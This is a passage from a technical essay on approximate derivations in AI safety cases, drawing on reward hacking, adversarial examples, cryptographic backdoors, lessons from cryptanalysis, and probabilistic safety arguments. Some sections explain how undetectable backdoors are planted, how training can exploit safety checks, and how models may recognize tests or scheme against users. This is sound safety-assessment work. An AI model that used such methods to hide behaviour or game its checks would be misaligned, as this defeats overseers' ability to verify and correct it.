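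Kwa and colleagues studied reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers as a substitute for human judgement. Developers train the language model to get high scores, with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. Heavy-tailed errors in the reward model can defeat that penalty. Suppose the original model gives some absurd answer one time in a million, and the reward model overrates it by 10,000 points. If the trained model gives that answer one time in 1,000, its average score rises by about 10, while the penalty is only about 0.006.

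The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light tails. The best answer that an automated search found for one of them was so unnatural that using it 1% of the time would have incurred a penalty of about 13 and raised the average score by about 0.02. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but the guarantee for light tails assumes that errors don't depend on true quality, and Kwa and colleagues think that real errors probably do.

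### Why gradient search is much stronger

Random selection is a weak search method. If the errors follow a bell curve, going from a thousand candidates to a billion less than doubles the largest error. An attacker who can calculate gradients does far better, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why.

Take a score that is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. The attacker changes each input by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight. All the changes then push the score the same way, and it moves by

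$$\varepsilon m n$$

If the attacker chose the directions at random, the changes would mostly cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical movement would be only $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$. For 10,000 inputs, the aligned movement is 100 times as large, or 100 standard deviations. The best of a million random attempts would reach about five standard deviations. The chance of hitting the fully aligned pattern at random is one in $2^{10{,}000}$, or about one in $10^{3{,}000}$.

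If the developer includes a check in the loss, training can exploit the check's errors, since the gradient gives the direction in which to move every weight at once. Training may also move the network to where the check's approximation no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this extremal Goodhart and points out that the problem may not show up under weak optimization. Accurate estimates on ordinary networks are therefore poor evidence that the estimate will be accurate on networks trained against it.

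### Adversarial examples

The best-documented case is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that changes too small for people to notice could change an image classifier's answer almost at will. Other networks, including ones trained on different data, often misclassified the same altered images.

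Goodfellow and colleagues then produced such images with a single gradient step. A network that misclassified about 1% of ordinary handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on digits with random noise of the same size hardly helped, and error rates remained at 86% to 90%. Training on the altered digits reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

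Twelve years later the problem was still unsolved. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a standard classifier that labels 94.78% of ordinary small photographs correctly. When an attacker may change each colour value by up to about 3% of its range, the classifier gets none of them right. One of the most robust networks in the study still gets 71% right, but that figure is an upper limit, since a better attack might find more failures.

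One proposed explanation is geometric. The images that the standard classifier confidently labels as a class such as "cat" vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of a class vary in only about 20. If the network's "cats" nearly fill the space of images, every photograph of a dog lies close to one of them. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional classes, as the explanation predicts. But robust networks differ from ordinary ones in other ways too, so this correlation doesn't establish that lower dimension causes the robustness.

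The 94.78% accuracy was measured correctly, and it still predicts accuracy well on photographs that nobody has tampered with. A derivation that predicted average accuracy equally well would be just as useless for predicting accuracy under attack.

### Backdoors that cannot be detected

An attacker who trains the network can build weak points into it as well as search for them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount.

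One of their methods works on any classifier. The company adds a small program that checks whether part of the application is a valid digital signature of the rest, and reverses the decision if it is. Only someone with the secret key can produce valid signatures. The bank can test as many applications as it likes, but it has no practical way to find even one that the backdoored classifier and the original would decide differently. The bank might still notice the extra program if it examined the network's weights.

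Another method defeats that examination too, for certain networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data, but draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient procedure can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network, even given all the weights and training data.

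This limits what any derivation can achieve. An efficient calculation that correctly certified honest networks of this kind as robust and refused to certify backdoored ones would be a backdoor detector, which the theorem rules out. So an efficient calculation that certifies the honest networks must also certify nearly all the backdoored ones, in which almost any input has a nearby adversarial example.

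*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to a class of deep networks. The backdoor lets the trainer find two very different inputs that give almost the same output. Backdoored networks have nearly the same probability distribution as honest ones, so even a test with unlimited computing power could not reliably distinguish them. This is possible because honest networks of this type contain such pairs too. The dishonest trainer differs only in knowing how to find them, and inspecting the weights can't establish whether a trainer has that knowledge.

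The theorems concern a special kind of network, whose first layer is random and never trained and whose later layers may not stretch or shrink distances too much. Developers normally train every layer of a language model. The theorems therefore show that no general method can certify every network, but not that anyone has hidden such a backdoor in a commercial model.

### When a defence is possible

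An assessor may not need to find a backdoor in advance if a monitor can detect the input that triggers it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses a function and then receives a randomly drawn trigger input. The attacker next makes a second version of the function that gives a different answer on the trigger but changes at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all answers. The defender receives either the original with a random input or the altered version with its trigger, and has to say which.

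With unlimited computing power, the defender usually wins if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of the given type can label in every possible way. The defender repeatedly learns a new function from samples of the suspect function's behaviour, then takes a majority vote of the learned functions on the input in question. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function, the input is probably a trigger. For $d$ of one million and $\varepsilon$ of one in a billion, the proof limits the defender's error rate to about 1.5%. But the general version of this method takes far too long to run.

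Some types of function allow a fast defence. A decision tree, for example, asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input and ends at a leaf containing the answer. If yes and no are equally likely at each question, a random input has about a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching a given leaf 30 questions deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million reaches any leaf that deep, so a monitor can flag the inputs that do.

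No efficient defence exists for general programs under standard cryptographic assumptions, because the attacker can use obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can work out how it works. Neural networks can imitate general programs, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence works on every possible network.

The game also helps the defender by making the attacker work with a randomly chosen trigger. Defence would be impossible without that rule, and a model that misbehaves only outside training has no such restriction. Christiano and colleagues add that defences based on relearning the function may fail for such a model, because a similar learning process produced the problem. They are more hopeful about defences that examine how a network reaches its answer, as the decision-tree monitor does.

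### Testing the replies

One reply is that ordinary training is a limited adversary. Gradient descent lowers the loss, so if the loss doesn't include the check, nothing directly optimizes the model to exploit the check's errors. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce their obfuscated construction, though they think a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. This reply is good when the developer is honest and has kept the check out of training, but it doesn't help against a dishonest trainer or an outside attacker.

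ARC proposes to handle obfuscation by watching training and recording each new structure as it forms, instead of trying to decipher the finished weights. The cryptographic construction partly supports this idea, because a defender who had the original secret key could easily recognize the trigger. However, the backdoor in Goldwasser and colleagues' one-layer networks is already present in the random starting weights, and training then proceeds normally, so an assessor who watched every step would see nothing wrong. To prevent this, the assessor would have to supply the random numbers or help generate them.

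Retraining the finished network does not reliably fix the problem either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to convert any network into one that computes the same function but doesn't change under gradient descent.

A simple precaution is never to train against the check. If the check had no influence on which model the developer chose, selection has not biased its error on that model, and a 3σ margin gives the usual confidence. But a developer who fails a model, changes something and tries again is selecting on the check, even if the check is never part of the training loss. The best result from 20 attempts is too favorable by about 1.9σ on average. The developer should therefore record every use of the check and increase the margin accordingly.

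The last step of ARC's plan is to train the model until its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe is acceptably small. This will only work if gradient descent can't exploit the estimator's errors, which is a much higher standard than accuracy on random networks.

ARC's reason for sampling data but not models is that nobody optimized the world to deceive, but there are exceptions. ARC itself mentions poisoned data, which somebody has altered to mislead. Another exception is prompts that attackers optimize to make the model fail. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to estimate how often people ask about homework, but not how often they will try a particular jailbreak.

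Another of ARC's ideas is to divide a model into pieces that are too simple to be deceptive and that can't work together to mislead. The second condition is needed because simple pieces can combine to produce a rare exception, as an example from Christiano and colleagues shows. Two logical formulas with 100 inputs can disagree on only one of the $2^{100}$ possible combinations, even though every gate in the altered formula receives every pattern of inputs at least one time in eight. Someone who inspected the gates one at a time would see nothing rare. The exception comes from the relationships between the pieces, which are the hardest part to analyse.

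The last reply is to use several checks with independent errors. If two such checks each pass one unsafe model in 740, then out of a million unsafe models, about 1,350 would pass the first check but only about two would pass both. Majka and El-Mhamdi also suggest combining several measures of the same goal.

But neural networks make poor independent checks on one another. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which two attack-resistant classifiers gave different answers, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. A person can agree with only one of the two classifiers, so the four classifiers used to generate the images had to match people half the time on average. The results for 17 other classifiers, which were not used to generate the images, are more informative. They agreed with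 people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

The outside classifiers therefore closed a little over half of the gap between guessing and human agreement, which makes them useful but far from independent. A developer would do better to combine different kinds of checks, such as an estimate from the weights, tests on real tasks and a limit on what the model can physically do. Someone would still have to search for cases where all of them fail at once, because separate error rates don't show how often the errors coincide.

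### Where the objection defeats a derivation

For claims about average behaviour in ordinary use, the objection usually just means that a larger margin is needed. Suppose an estimated failure rate is typically wrong by a factor of three (one standard deviation), and the logarithm of the error follows a bell curve. A 3σ margin then requires the estimate to be 27 times below the limit. If the developer picks the best of 20 versions, the same level of confidence requires a factor of about 66, and for the best of a million it requires about 700. A developer might well achieve these large margins, but they are reliable only if the bell curve also describes the rare, extreme errors in its tail.

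An average-case claim can be true even of a classifier with a backdoor. The bank's classifier has to be about as accurate on ordinary applications as one without a backdoor, or simple tests would expose it. A derivation of its accuracy could therefore be right, even though a derivation that nobody can get a loan by adjusting the last digits would be wrong.

The objection holds against a derivation when an optimizer can find errors larger than any practical margin. This happens when an attacker can follow gradients and the claim has to hold for every input, or when training directly lowers the estimate and nobody has proved a bound on its error. It also happens when an untrusted party trained the network and the assessor has only the finished weights. Reducing the average error doesn't help in these cases. The developer needs a proven bound on the error, or a safeguard that works even if the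 estimate is wrong.

A model that aims to pass the check is harder to classify, because nobody can say how much search its reasoning is equivalent to. If the developer can't rule out such a model by other means, an assessor should give no credit to a check that the model could understand and influence. A calculation from the weights is harder for the model to influence than a behavioural test, since a model can't choose its weights as freely as its answers, but it can still affect its weights through its behaviour during training. The safety case should therefore state how many models the developer tried, whether any training used the check, who supplied the random numbers and what the model could have learned about the check.

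## Cryptography: confidence without proof against an adversary

Cryptographers also face adversaries who search for the exact cases where a design fails, yet they rely on unproved claims. Banks and browsers depend on public-key systems, in which anyone can use a published key to encrypt a message or check a signature, but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt or sign. Nobody has proved any practical system of this kind secure outright.

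The published key determines the secret key, so an attacker with unlimited time could find the secret key by trying every possibility. A proof of security would have to show that no fast method exists, which would also settle the open question of whether P equals NP. Lance Fortnow explained in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that researchers lack the tools for such proofs, so they rely on assumptions about which problems are hard.

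### What a security proof proves

Cryptographers call a reduction a security proof. A reduction is a procedure that would turn any successful attack on the system into a solution to a problem that people believe is hard. In *Provable Security in Cryptography*, Baignères (2007) credits Rabin with the first system to have such a proof.

RSA signatures are an example. The public key contains an exponent $e$ and a large number $N$, the product of two secret primes. Anyone can raise a number to the power $e$ and keep the remainder after dividing by $N$. Reversing this, called taking a root, seems to be hard without the primes. In the Full Domain Hash scheme, the signer uses a hash function to turn the message into a random-looking number, then publishes that number's root as the signature. According to *Optimal Security Proofs for Full Domain Hash*, the scheme is widely used and underlies several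 standards.

Suppose we have a program that forges these signatures, and we want to use it to find the root of a number $y$. We run the forger and supply the hash values it requests. For most messages we pick a random $r$ and give $r^e$ as the hash, so we know the root and can sign the message on request. For one message, chosen at random, we give $y$. If the forger forges a signature on that message, the signature is the root of $y$.

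If the forger asks for $2^{60}$ hashes, we choose the right message only about one time in $2^{60}$. The proof is therefore consistent with forging being $2^{60}$ times easier than taking roots. A better reduction hides $y$ in many hash values and loses a factor of only about 2.7 times the number of signatures the forger sees. A variant of the scheme, PSS, adds random bits to each message, and its reduction loses almost nothing.

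Suppose that taking a root requires $2^{112}$ operations, a common estimate for 2,048-bit keys, and that the forger sees $2^{30}$ signatures.

| Reduction | Factor lost | Least effort for a forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $2^{60}$ | $2^{52}$ operations |
| Improved | About $2^{31}$ | About $2^{81}$ operations |
| PSS | About 1 | About $2^{112}$ operations |

The original guarantee is of no use, because the attacker has already spent $2^{60}$ operations on hashes. Raising the guarantee to $2^{112}$ operations would take a key nearly three times as long. Nobody has published an attack that exploits the gap, but a user who keeps the shorter key is relying on that rather than on the original proof.

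### Treating a hash function as random

The reduction works only because we supplied the hash values ourselves. A real forger would compute them with a public function, which is a short, deterministic program. The proof instead assumes the random oracle model, in which everyone gets hash values from a box that returns a fresh random value for each new input.

In 1998, Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi built signature and encryption schemes that are secure in the random oracle model, which treats the hash function as a random function, but insecure with any real hash function (*The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, 2000). Roughly, their signer checks whether a message is a program that predicts the hash function's output, and reveals the secret key if it is. No program can predict a random function, since a guess at 256 random bits succeeds one time in $2^{256}$. But a real hash function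 is itself a program, so an attacker can submit its code and get the key.

This counterexample refuted the common belief, as Canetti and colleagues put it, that a proof in the random oracle model rules out structural flaws. Designers kept using the model because nobody would build such a scheme by accident and the widely used signature schemes have not been broken this way. They treat hash values as random until someone points out a connection that matters, which resembles ARC's presumption of independence. The good record comes from schemes whose designers wanted them to be secure, so it would be poor evidence about a scheme from someone who wanted a hidden weakness.

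### Koblitz and Menezes's criticism

The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have criticized "provable security" since 2004. They object that the phrase implies more than a reduction proves, that designers often ignore how loose a reduction is when they choose key sizes, and that the formal definitions omit real attacks, such as measuring a device's power consumption. Proofs can also be wrong. In 2001, Victor Shoup pointed out a gap in the security proof of OAEP, a widely adopted encryption method from 1994. Other cryptographers then repaired the proof for OAEP used with RSA.

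Defenders reply that Shoup could find the gap because the claim and its proof were precise enough to check. Reductions also let attackers concentrate on a few mathematical problems instead of hundreds of separate schemes. These are good reasons to use reductions to find out what has to be true for a system to be secure, but they don't resolve the complaint about key sizes, since a loose reduction still can't justify a short key.

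### Where confidence in the assumptions comes from

Confidence that a problem is hard comes mostly from years of failed public attacks. The US standards institute NIST has run open competitions in which teams publish designs and try to break one another's. Designers also offer weakened versions as targets, which give early warning. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK-256, a challenge version of a candidate signature scheme, that recovers keys in under four hours on a 96-core server. The model also made an attack on seven of the ten rounds of the AES-128 cipher at least 200 times faster, but that attack is still impractical, and neither attack affected a system in use.

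Key sizes provide a margin by making the best known attack require more computation than an attacker can perform. If an attacker can perform $2^{90}$ operations and the best known attack takes $2^{128}$, the attack would have to become about 275 billion times faster to succeed.

In November 2026 Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm that tested these margins. The algorithm works on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, which underlie NIST's new standards for cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one of these standards, ML-KEM, protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare's network. For certain structured lattices of degree $n$, the new attack takes about $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps, a number that grows with $n$ far more slowly than cryptographers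 had believed possible.

The formula $n^{\log_2 n}$ omits a constant in the exponent, so the alarming figure of $2^{64}$ that comes from substituting ML-KEM's degree of 256 does not estimate the work an attack would take. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that attacking even the smallest version of ML-KEM would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, much more than older attacks need. Gao, Han and Hu (2026), in *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families*, likewise found faster attacks on seven lattice designs as their sizes grow, but did not show that the designs are any weaker at their actual sizes.

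The panel still expects the quantum attack to improve. It recommends the highest security level each application can support, combinations of schemes with different mathematical foundations, and systems whose parts engineers can replace quickly. But Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises existing users to change nothing for now, because a mistake while switching is more dangerous than the new attack. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards and wants organizations to adopt them faster, since the older systems are much easier targets for a quantum computer.

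### SHA-1 and SIKE

Attacks on the hash function SHA-1 improved gradually. Its designers intended finding two messages with the same hash to take about $2^{80}$ operations. In 2005 researchers described an attack that needed about $2^{69}$, and later work reduced the estimate to about $2^{61}$, roughly half a million times fewer than the designers intended. Researchers produced two such messages in 2017. Users had twelve years' warning, and a replacement had been available since 2001.

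SIKE, a public-key system based on secret maps between elliptic curves, was broken with almost no warning. It advanced to the fourth round of NIST's competition in July 2022, and within weeks Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key for its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. The public key revealed what the secret map did to certain points, but cryptographers had believed that finding the map was still hard. That information, combined with a theorem from 1997, made the problem easy. Finding such maps without that information still appears to be hard.

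Longer keys could not have made SIKE secure, because the new attack's running time grew only slowly with key size. Researchers had not found the flaw in eleven years of study, several of them in a public competition.

### Two hypotheses that were almost right

In October 2026 two well-known hardness hypotheses from complexity theory failed in a much milder way. Deployed cryptography doesn't depend on them. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of $n$ add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of $n$ points, and the textbook method takes about $n^3$ steps. The hypotheses were that no method could lower either exponent by any fixed amount.

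In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses with an algorithm discovered by Anthropic's Claude, which they simplified and strengthened. The exponent in the running time fell from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. Ignoring constant factors, the 3SUM improvement saves about 1% of the work for a list of a million numbers. To halve the work, the list would need about $10^{376}$ numbers.

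Much of the evidence for the hypotheses had been decades of failed attempts to refute them, as it is for cryptographic assumptions. Bill Gasarch gave this as a reason to believe them in notes he later published in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026). But the failures were not independent. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had themselves tried a similar approach with different algebraic identities, without success. A hundred failed attempts with similar tools may provide little more evidence than a single failure.

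Later that month OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, the conjecture that solving a standard type of logic puzzle with $n$ variables takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some positive constant $c$. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm reduces the exponent to about $n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that it will never beat the standard solvers in practice.

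*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) showed that many results based on the false hypothesis still hold under a weaker one from 1990, which allows slightly smaller exponents. Gasarch suggests assuming less, for example only that 3SUM can't be solved in fewer than about $n^{1.5}$ steps.

A false belief does less damage when the conclusion needed only part of it. Suppose a system is safe as long as 3SUM on a billion numbers takes at least $10^{15}$ steps. The old hypothesis implied about $10^{18}$, and the new algorithm lowers that by less than 2%. The exponent could fall to 1.67 before this claim failed, whereas a claim that needed the exponent to be exactly 2 is already false.

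A security margin therefore protects against assumptions that are slightly wrong, but SIKE's assumption was badly wrong. Nobody could have predicted from the number of failed attacks how wrong it would be, so cryptographers need replacement schemes as well as margins.

### What carries over to AI safety

AI developers can invite public attacks on their safeguards, as cryptographers do with their designs, by giving outsiders access, paying for successful attacks and publishing weakened versions whose failure would give early warning. Failed attacks are useful evidence only if people report them. The Cryptography Incident Review Group asks AI companies to say which systems resisted attack by their models and how much effort the companies spent. Assessors of AI systems need the same information about attacks on safeguards.

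Security margins carry over from cryptography to AI safety when developers can measure an attacker's effort. If skilled testers need 1,000 hours to defeat a safeguard and the expected attackers have ten hours, the developer has some margin against better attack methods. That margin disappears if somebody publishes a technique that anyone can copy.

AI developers can also adopt cryptographers' practices of replacing schemes and combining different ones. Browsers typically pair ML-KEM with an older algorithm, so an attacker has to break both. A developer can similarly put a model behind safeguards that work in different ways, and keep the ability to withdraw it. But withdrawing a model does nothing about stolen copies of its weights, just as a new cipher doesn't protect messages an enemy has already recorded.

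Cryptographers also have a fixed target. ML-KEM is the same algorithm for everyone, so each failed attack adds to the same body of evidence that it is secure. Developers replace or retrain AI models every few months, so researchers have to start gathering evidence again for each new version.

Cryptographers also have a precise definition of a break. Anyone can run the public check to see whether a forged signature passes, whereas people can disagree about whether a model's answer was harmful, and a model that misleads its overseers may leave no evidence that anything went wrong. The formal definition of a break can be too narrow, as Koblitz and Menezes complain, but most AI safety claims don't yet have a formal definition of failure.

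Time may be the hardest to replace. It took eleven years to break SIKE, but a new AI model may get only weeks of testing before release. AI systems that search for attacks could make up some of the difference, as they have begun to do in cryptography. Developers could also keep the safeguards around a model unchanged when they replace the model. A filter or access control that stays the same for years can build up a record of failed attacks, although a more capable model may strain it in ways the earlier attacks did not test.

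## Putting a number on a safety argument that contains an approximate derivation

A derivation may put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but the derivation itself is far more likely than that to be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) dealt with this problem in *Probing the Improbable*, whose main example was the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. If $X$ is the disaster and $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

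$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

Suppose the derivation gives $10^{-9}$, the assessor is 99% sure that it is sound, and the chance of disaster if it is unsound is $10^{-3}$. The total is

$$0.99 \times 10^{-9} + 0.01 \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-5}$$

which is 10,000 times the derived figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a better calculation that gave $10^{-12}$ would make no noticeable difference. To justify a total near $10^{-9}$, the assessor would have to reduce the doubt about the argument from 1% to about one in a million, and few arguments deserve that much trust.

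The derivation supplies only the first of the three inputs. The chance that the argument is unsound can be estimated from a track record. Using the earlier record of 48 accurate estimates out of 50, that chance is about one in 17, and the total above rises to about 6 in 100,000. Ord and colleagues also suggest checking the theory, the model of the particular situation and the calculation separately. For example, the designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge left an effect out of their model, while much of the trouble with Sleipner A was in the calculation.

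If the argument is unsound, the chance of disaster is roughly what the assessor would have estimated without the derivation, from tests, similar systems and safeguards. It is usually well below 1, because an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. But some flaws, such as a hidden cause that links three supposedly independent conditions, also make disaster more likely. The assessor should raise the estimate if such a flaw is plausible.

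### Arguments that share an assumption

A developer can also support the same claim with several arguments, such as a derivation and a set of tests. Safety engineers call this a multi-legged argument. Bloomfield and Littlewood's *Multi-legged Arguments* (2003) analyses how much it helps.

Suppose each of two arguments has a 10% chance of being unsound. If their flaws are independent, both are unsound only 1% of the time. Now suppose half of each argument's 10% comes from an assumption they share, such as that the prompts an AI system receives next month will resemble last month's. If that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, both arguments are unsound about 5.3% of the time. Adding a third argument with the same assumption would lower the chance that all of them are unsound only to 5.0%, whereas halving the chance that the assumption is false would lower the original 5.3% to 2.8%.

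Littlewood and Wright (2007) worked through an idealized case in *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. In one plausible version, adding a second argument cut the doubt to a third. They also showed that a second argument can support the claim at every point and still leave the assessor less confident.

A test result can be so good that it weakens a safety argument. Suppose even a safe model should set off about five false alarms in a long test, and the alarm has a 1% chance of being broken. If the test produces no alarms, the chance that the alarm is broken rises to about 60%, because a working one would stay silent less than 1% of the time. Any earlier argument that relied on the same alarm also becomes weaker.

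### Adding a modest belief to clean tests

To combine theory with test results by Bayes' rule, an assessor normally has to give a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people can do honestly. Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less and uses the worst case for everything the assessor doesn't specify.

Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues justified the basic step in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims* (2011). Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system's failure rate is below $10^{-5}$ and says nothing more. If the expert is wrong, the system might be certain to fail, so the statement only supports the claim that the expected failure rate is at most about one in 100. This is the argument-failure formula with the last input set to 1.

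Tests improve the bound a great deal. Suppose the assessor believes with probability $\theta$ that the failure rate is practically zero, and the system then passes $N$ independent tests. The expected failure rate is at most

$$\max_p \frac{(1-\theta)\,p\,(1-p)^N}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-p)^N} \approx \frac{1-\theta}{e\,\theta N}$$

where the approximation holds for $\theta$ near 1. The worst case is a failure rate of around $1/N$. A much higher rate would probably have shown up in the tests, and a much lower one would do little harm.

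| Belief that the failure rate is practically zero | Highest expected failures per million uses, after a million clean tests |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.04 |
| 99% | 0.004 |

Without some initial belief there is no bound, because the worst case is then an assessor who started out sure that the system was bad. So even a theory that deserves only modest belief can be worth having.

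The theory helps less if the assessor wants high confidence that the failure rate is below a limit. For 95% confidence in a limit of one in a million, an assessor who starts with 50% belief in the theory needs 2.9 million clean tests, barely fewer than the rule of three requires, while one who starts with 90% needs about 750,000. The theory also has to predict a rate well below the limit. If it predicts only a rate just under one in a million, the tests may add almost nothing, since they can't distinguish that from a rate just over one in a million.

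### The case against numbers

A critic can fairly object that nobody knows the chance that an argument is unsound, and all of this depends on that number. A track record covers only the kinds of flaw that have turned up before, and the next one may be new. If a reasonable range for that chance in the first example is 0.1% to 10%, the total ranges from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$, and a safety case that reports only $10^{-5}$ hides that uncertainty. A developer also has a motive to adjust the inputs with the least evidence behind them until the total meets the limit, and an outsider could hardly prove that a 1% chance should have been 3%.

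Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' statements about losing control of their systems are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore recommends that investigators concentrate on producing concrete evidence and publish enough of it for other scientists to judge it for themselves. That is good advice with or without numbers, because a published probability is of little use to people who can't see what it is based on.

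Grading risks in words doesn't remove the difficulty, though. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes from four lines of argument that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" in its models. According to the report, experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of the training actually used each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

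Suppose "unlikely" means 10% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%. If the assessor starts from even odds and the four lines are independent, the combined chance is about 0.2%. If all four rest on the same evidence, it is still 10%. "Very unlikely" could describe either figure, so a reader needs to know how much the lines overlap to tell which is meant. They probably overlap somewhat. For example, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the test results for both current and earlier models.

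Describing risk in words also makes changes hard to interpret. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic's rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment went from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August. A reader can't tell from these ratings whether the estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold.

Rough numbers are safer for rejecting a claim than for approving one. If the estimated risk is between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, a claim of $10^{-9}$ fails whichever end is right. If the limit is $10^{-5}$, the estimate can't show whether the system meets it, but the assessor then knows to investigate the doubt about the argument.

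### Writing the derivation into a safety case

In a safety case, the derivation should support one narrow claim, and each of its premises should be written out as a further claim that someone can challenge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows where a theoretical step might fit. It concerns an AI agent trained by debate, a game in which AI systems argue against each other. The sketch rests on four claims: the agent has become good at the game, being good at it means the agent is mostly honest, the agent won't become much less honest in use, and its work can tolerate some errors.

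The second claim most needs theory. The fourth limits the harm when the others fail. If each of the first three had an independent 90% chance of being true, there would be a 27% chance that at least one was false. The developer would then depend heavily on the agent's work being tolerant of errors.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called Assurance 2.0. Its users write a positive account of why the claim holds and a negative account in which they look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step. They then state the risk that remains. A developer can answer a defeater with evidence or by changing the system. Any remaining doubt belongs in the probability that the argument is unsound.

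Approximations need separate treatment because everyone already knows they are false. Barrett and colleagues use the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehood" for an idealization that is untrue but useful, and ask whether it is "true enough" for the decision at hand. They examined two very different arguments and found such idealizations in both.

The developer can make the question testable by first working out how wrong the idealization would have to be to change the decision. In the forbidden-token example, the decision changes if the bell curve understates the failure rate by a factor of 3.4, and the Laplace distribution gave about 1,500 times as many failures. So the developer can't treat the bell curve as true enough for that claim until somebody has checked the tail. The claim about the average gap hardly depends on which curve is right.

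Barrett and colleagues also worry that a safety case, particularly one written by an AI, can look coherent when nobody responsible understands it. They want decision-makers to show that they can explain the argument, reason about it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it, and to list what they don't understand. For example, someone about to approve the forbidden-token estimate might have to predict how it would change if the tail were heavier.

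Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. They considered the danger of scheming, in which the agent secretly works against its users. The exercise led them to withdraw an argument about oversight that they had inherited, and to raise three problems of timing. There may be a delay between detecting a problem and responding, the agent may become more capable during the period the case covers, and some of its code will already be in robots that customers have bought, where shutting down the agent would have no effect on it. The exercise was role-play rather than a real decision, and they haven't yet tried their tests of understanding on anyone.

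### From a derivation to a decision

Suppose a company wants a language model to handle requests about customers' accounts. One token makes the connected software delete a record, and the company will tolerate one permanent wrong deletion in ten million requests. A calculation from the weights, with a margin for its usual error, puts the rate at no more than one in 100 million. (No current method can give such a figure for a trained language model, so the case is hypothetical.)

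The company writes down the main defeaters:

| Defeater | Response | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The real tail is heavier than the calculation assumes | Compare 50 earlier estimates with measured rates | 1 in 17 that the bound is wrong |
| The company chose this version because its estimate was low | Check the log, which shows that the estimate came after the choice | Very little |
| Customers send new kinds of request | None before release | 2% of requests, on which the calculation gets no credit |
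| Attackers write requests that trigger deletions | Prove that the access controls let users delete only their own records | The premises of the proof |

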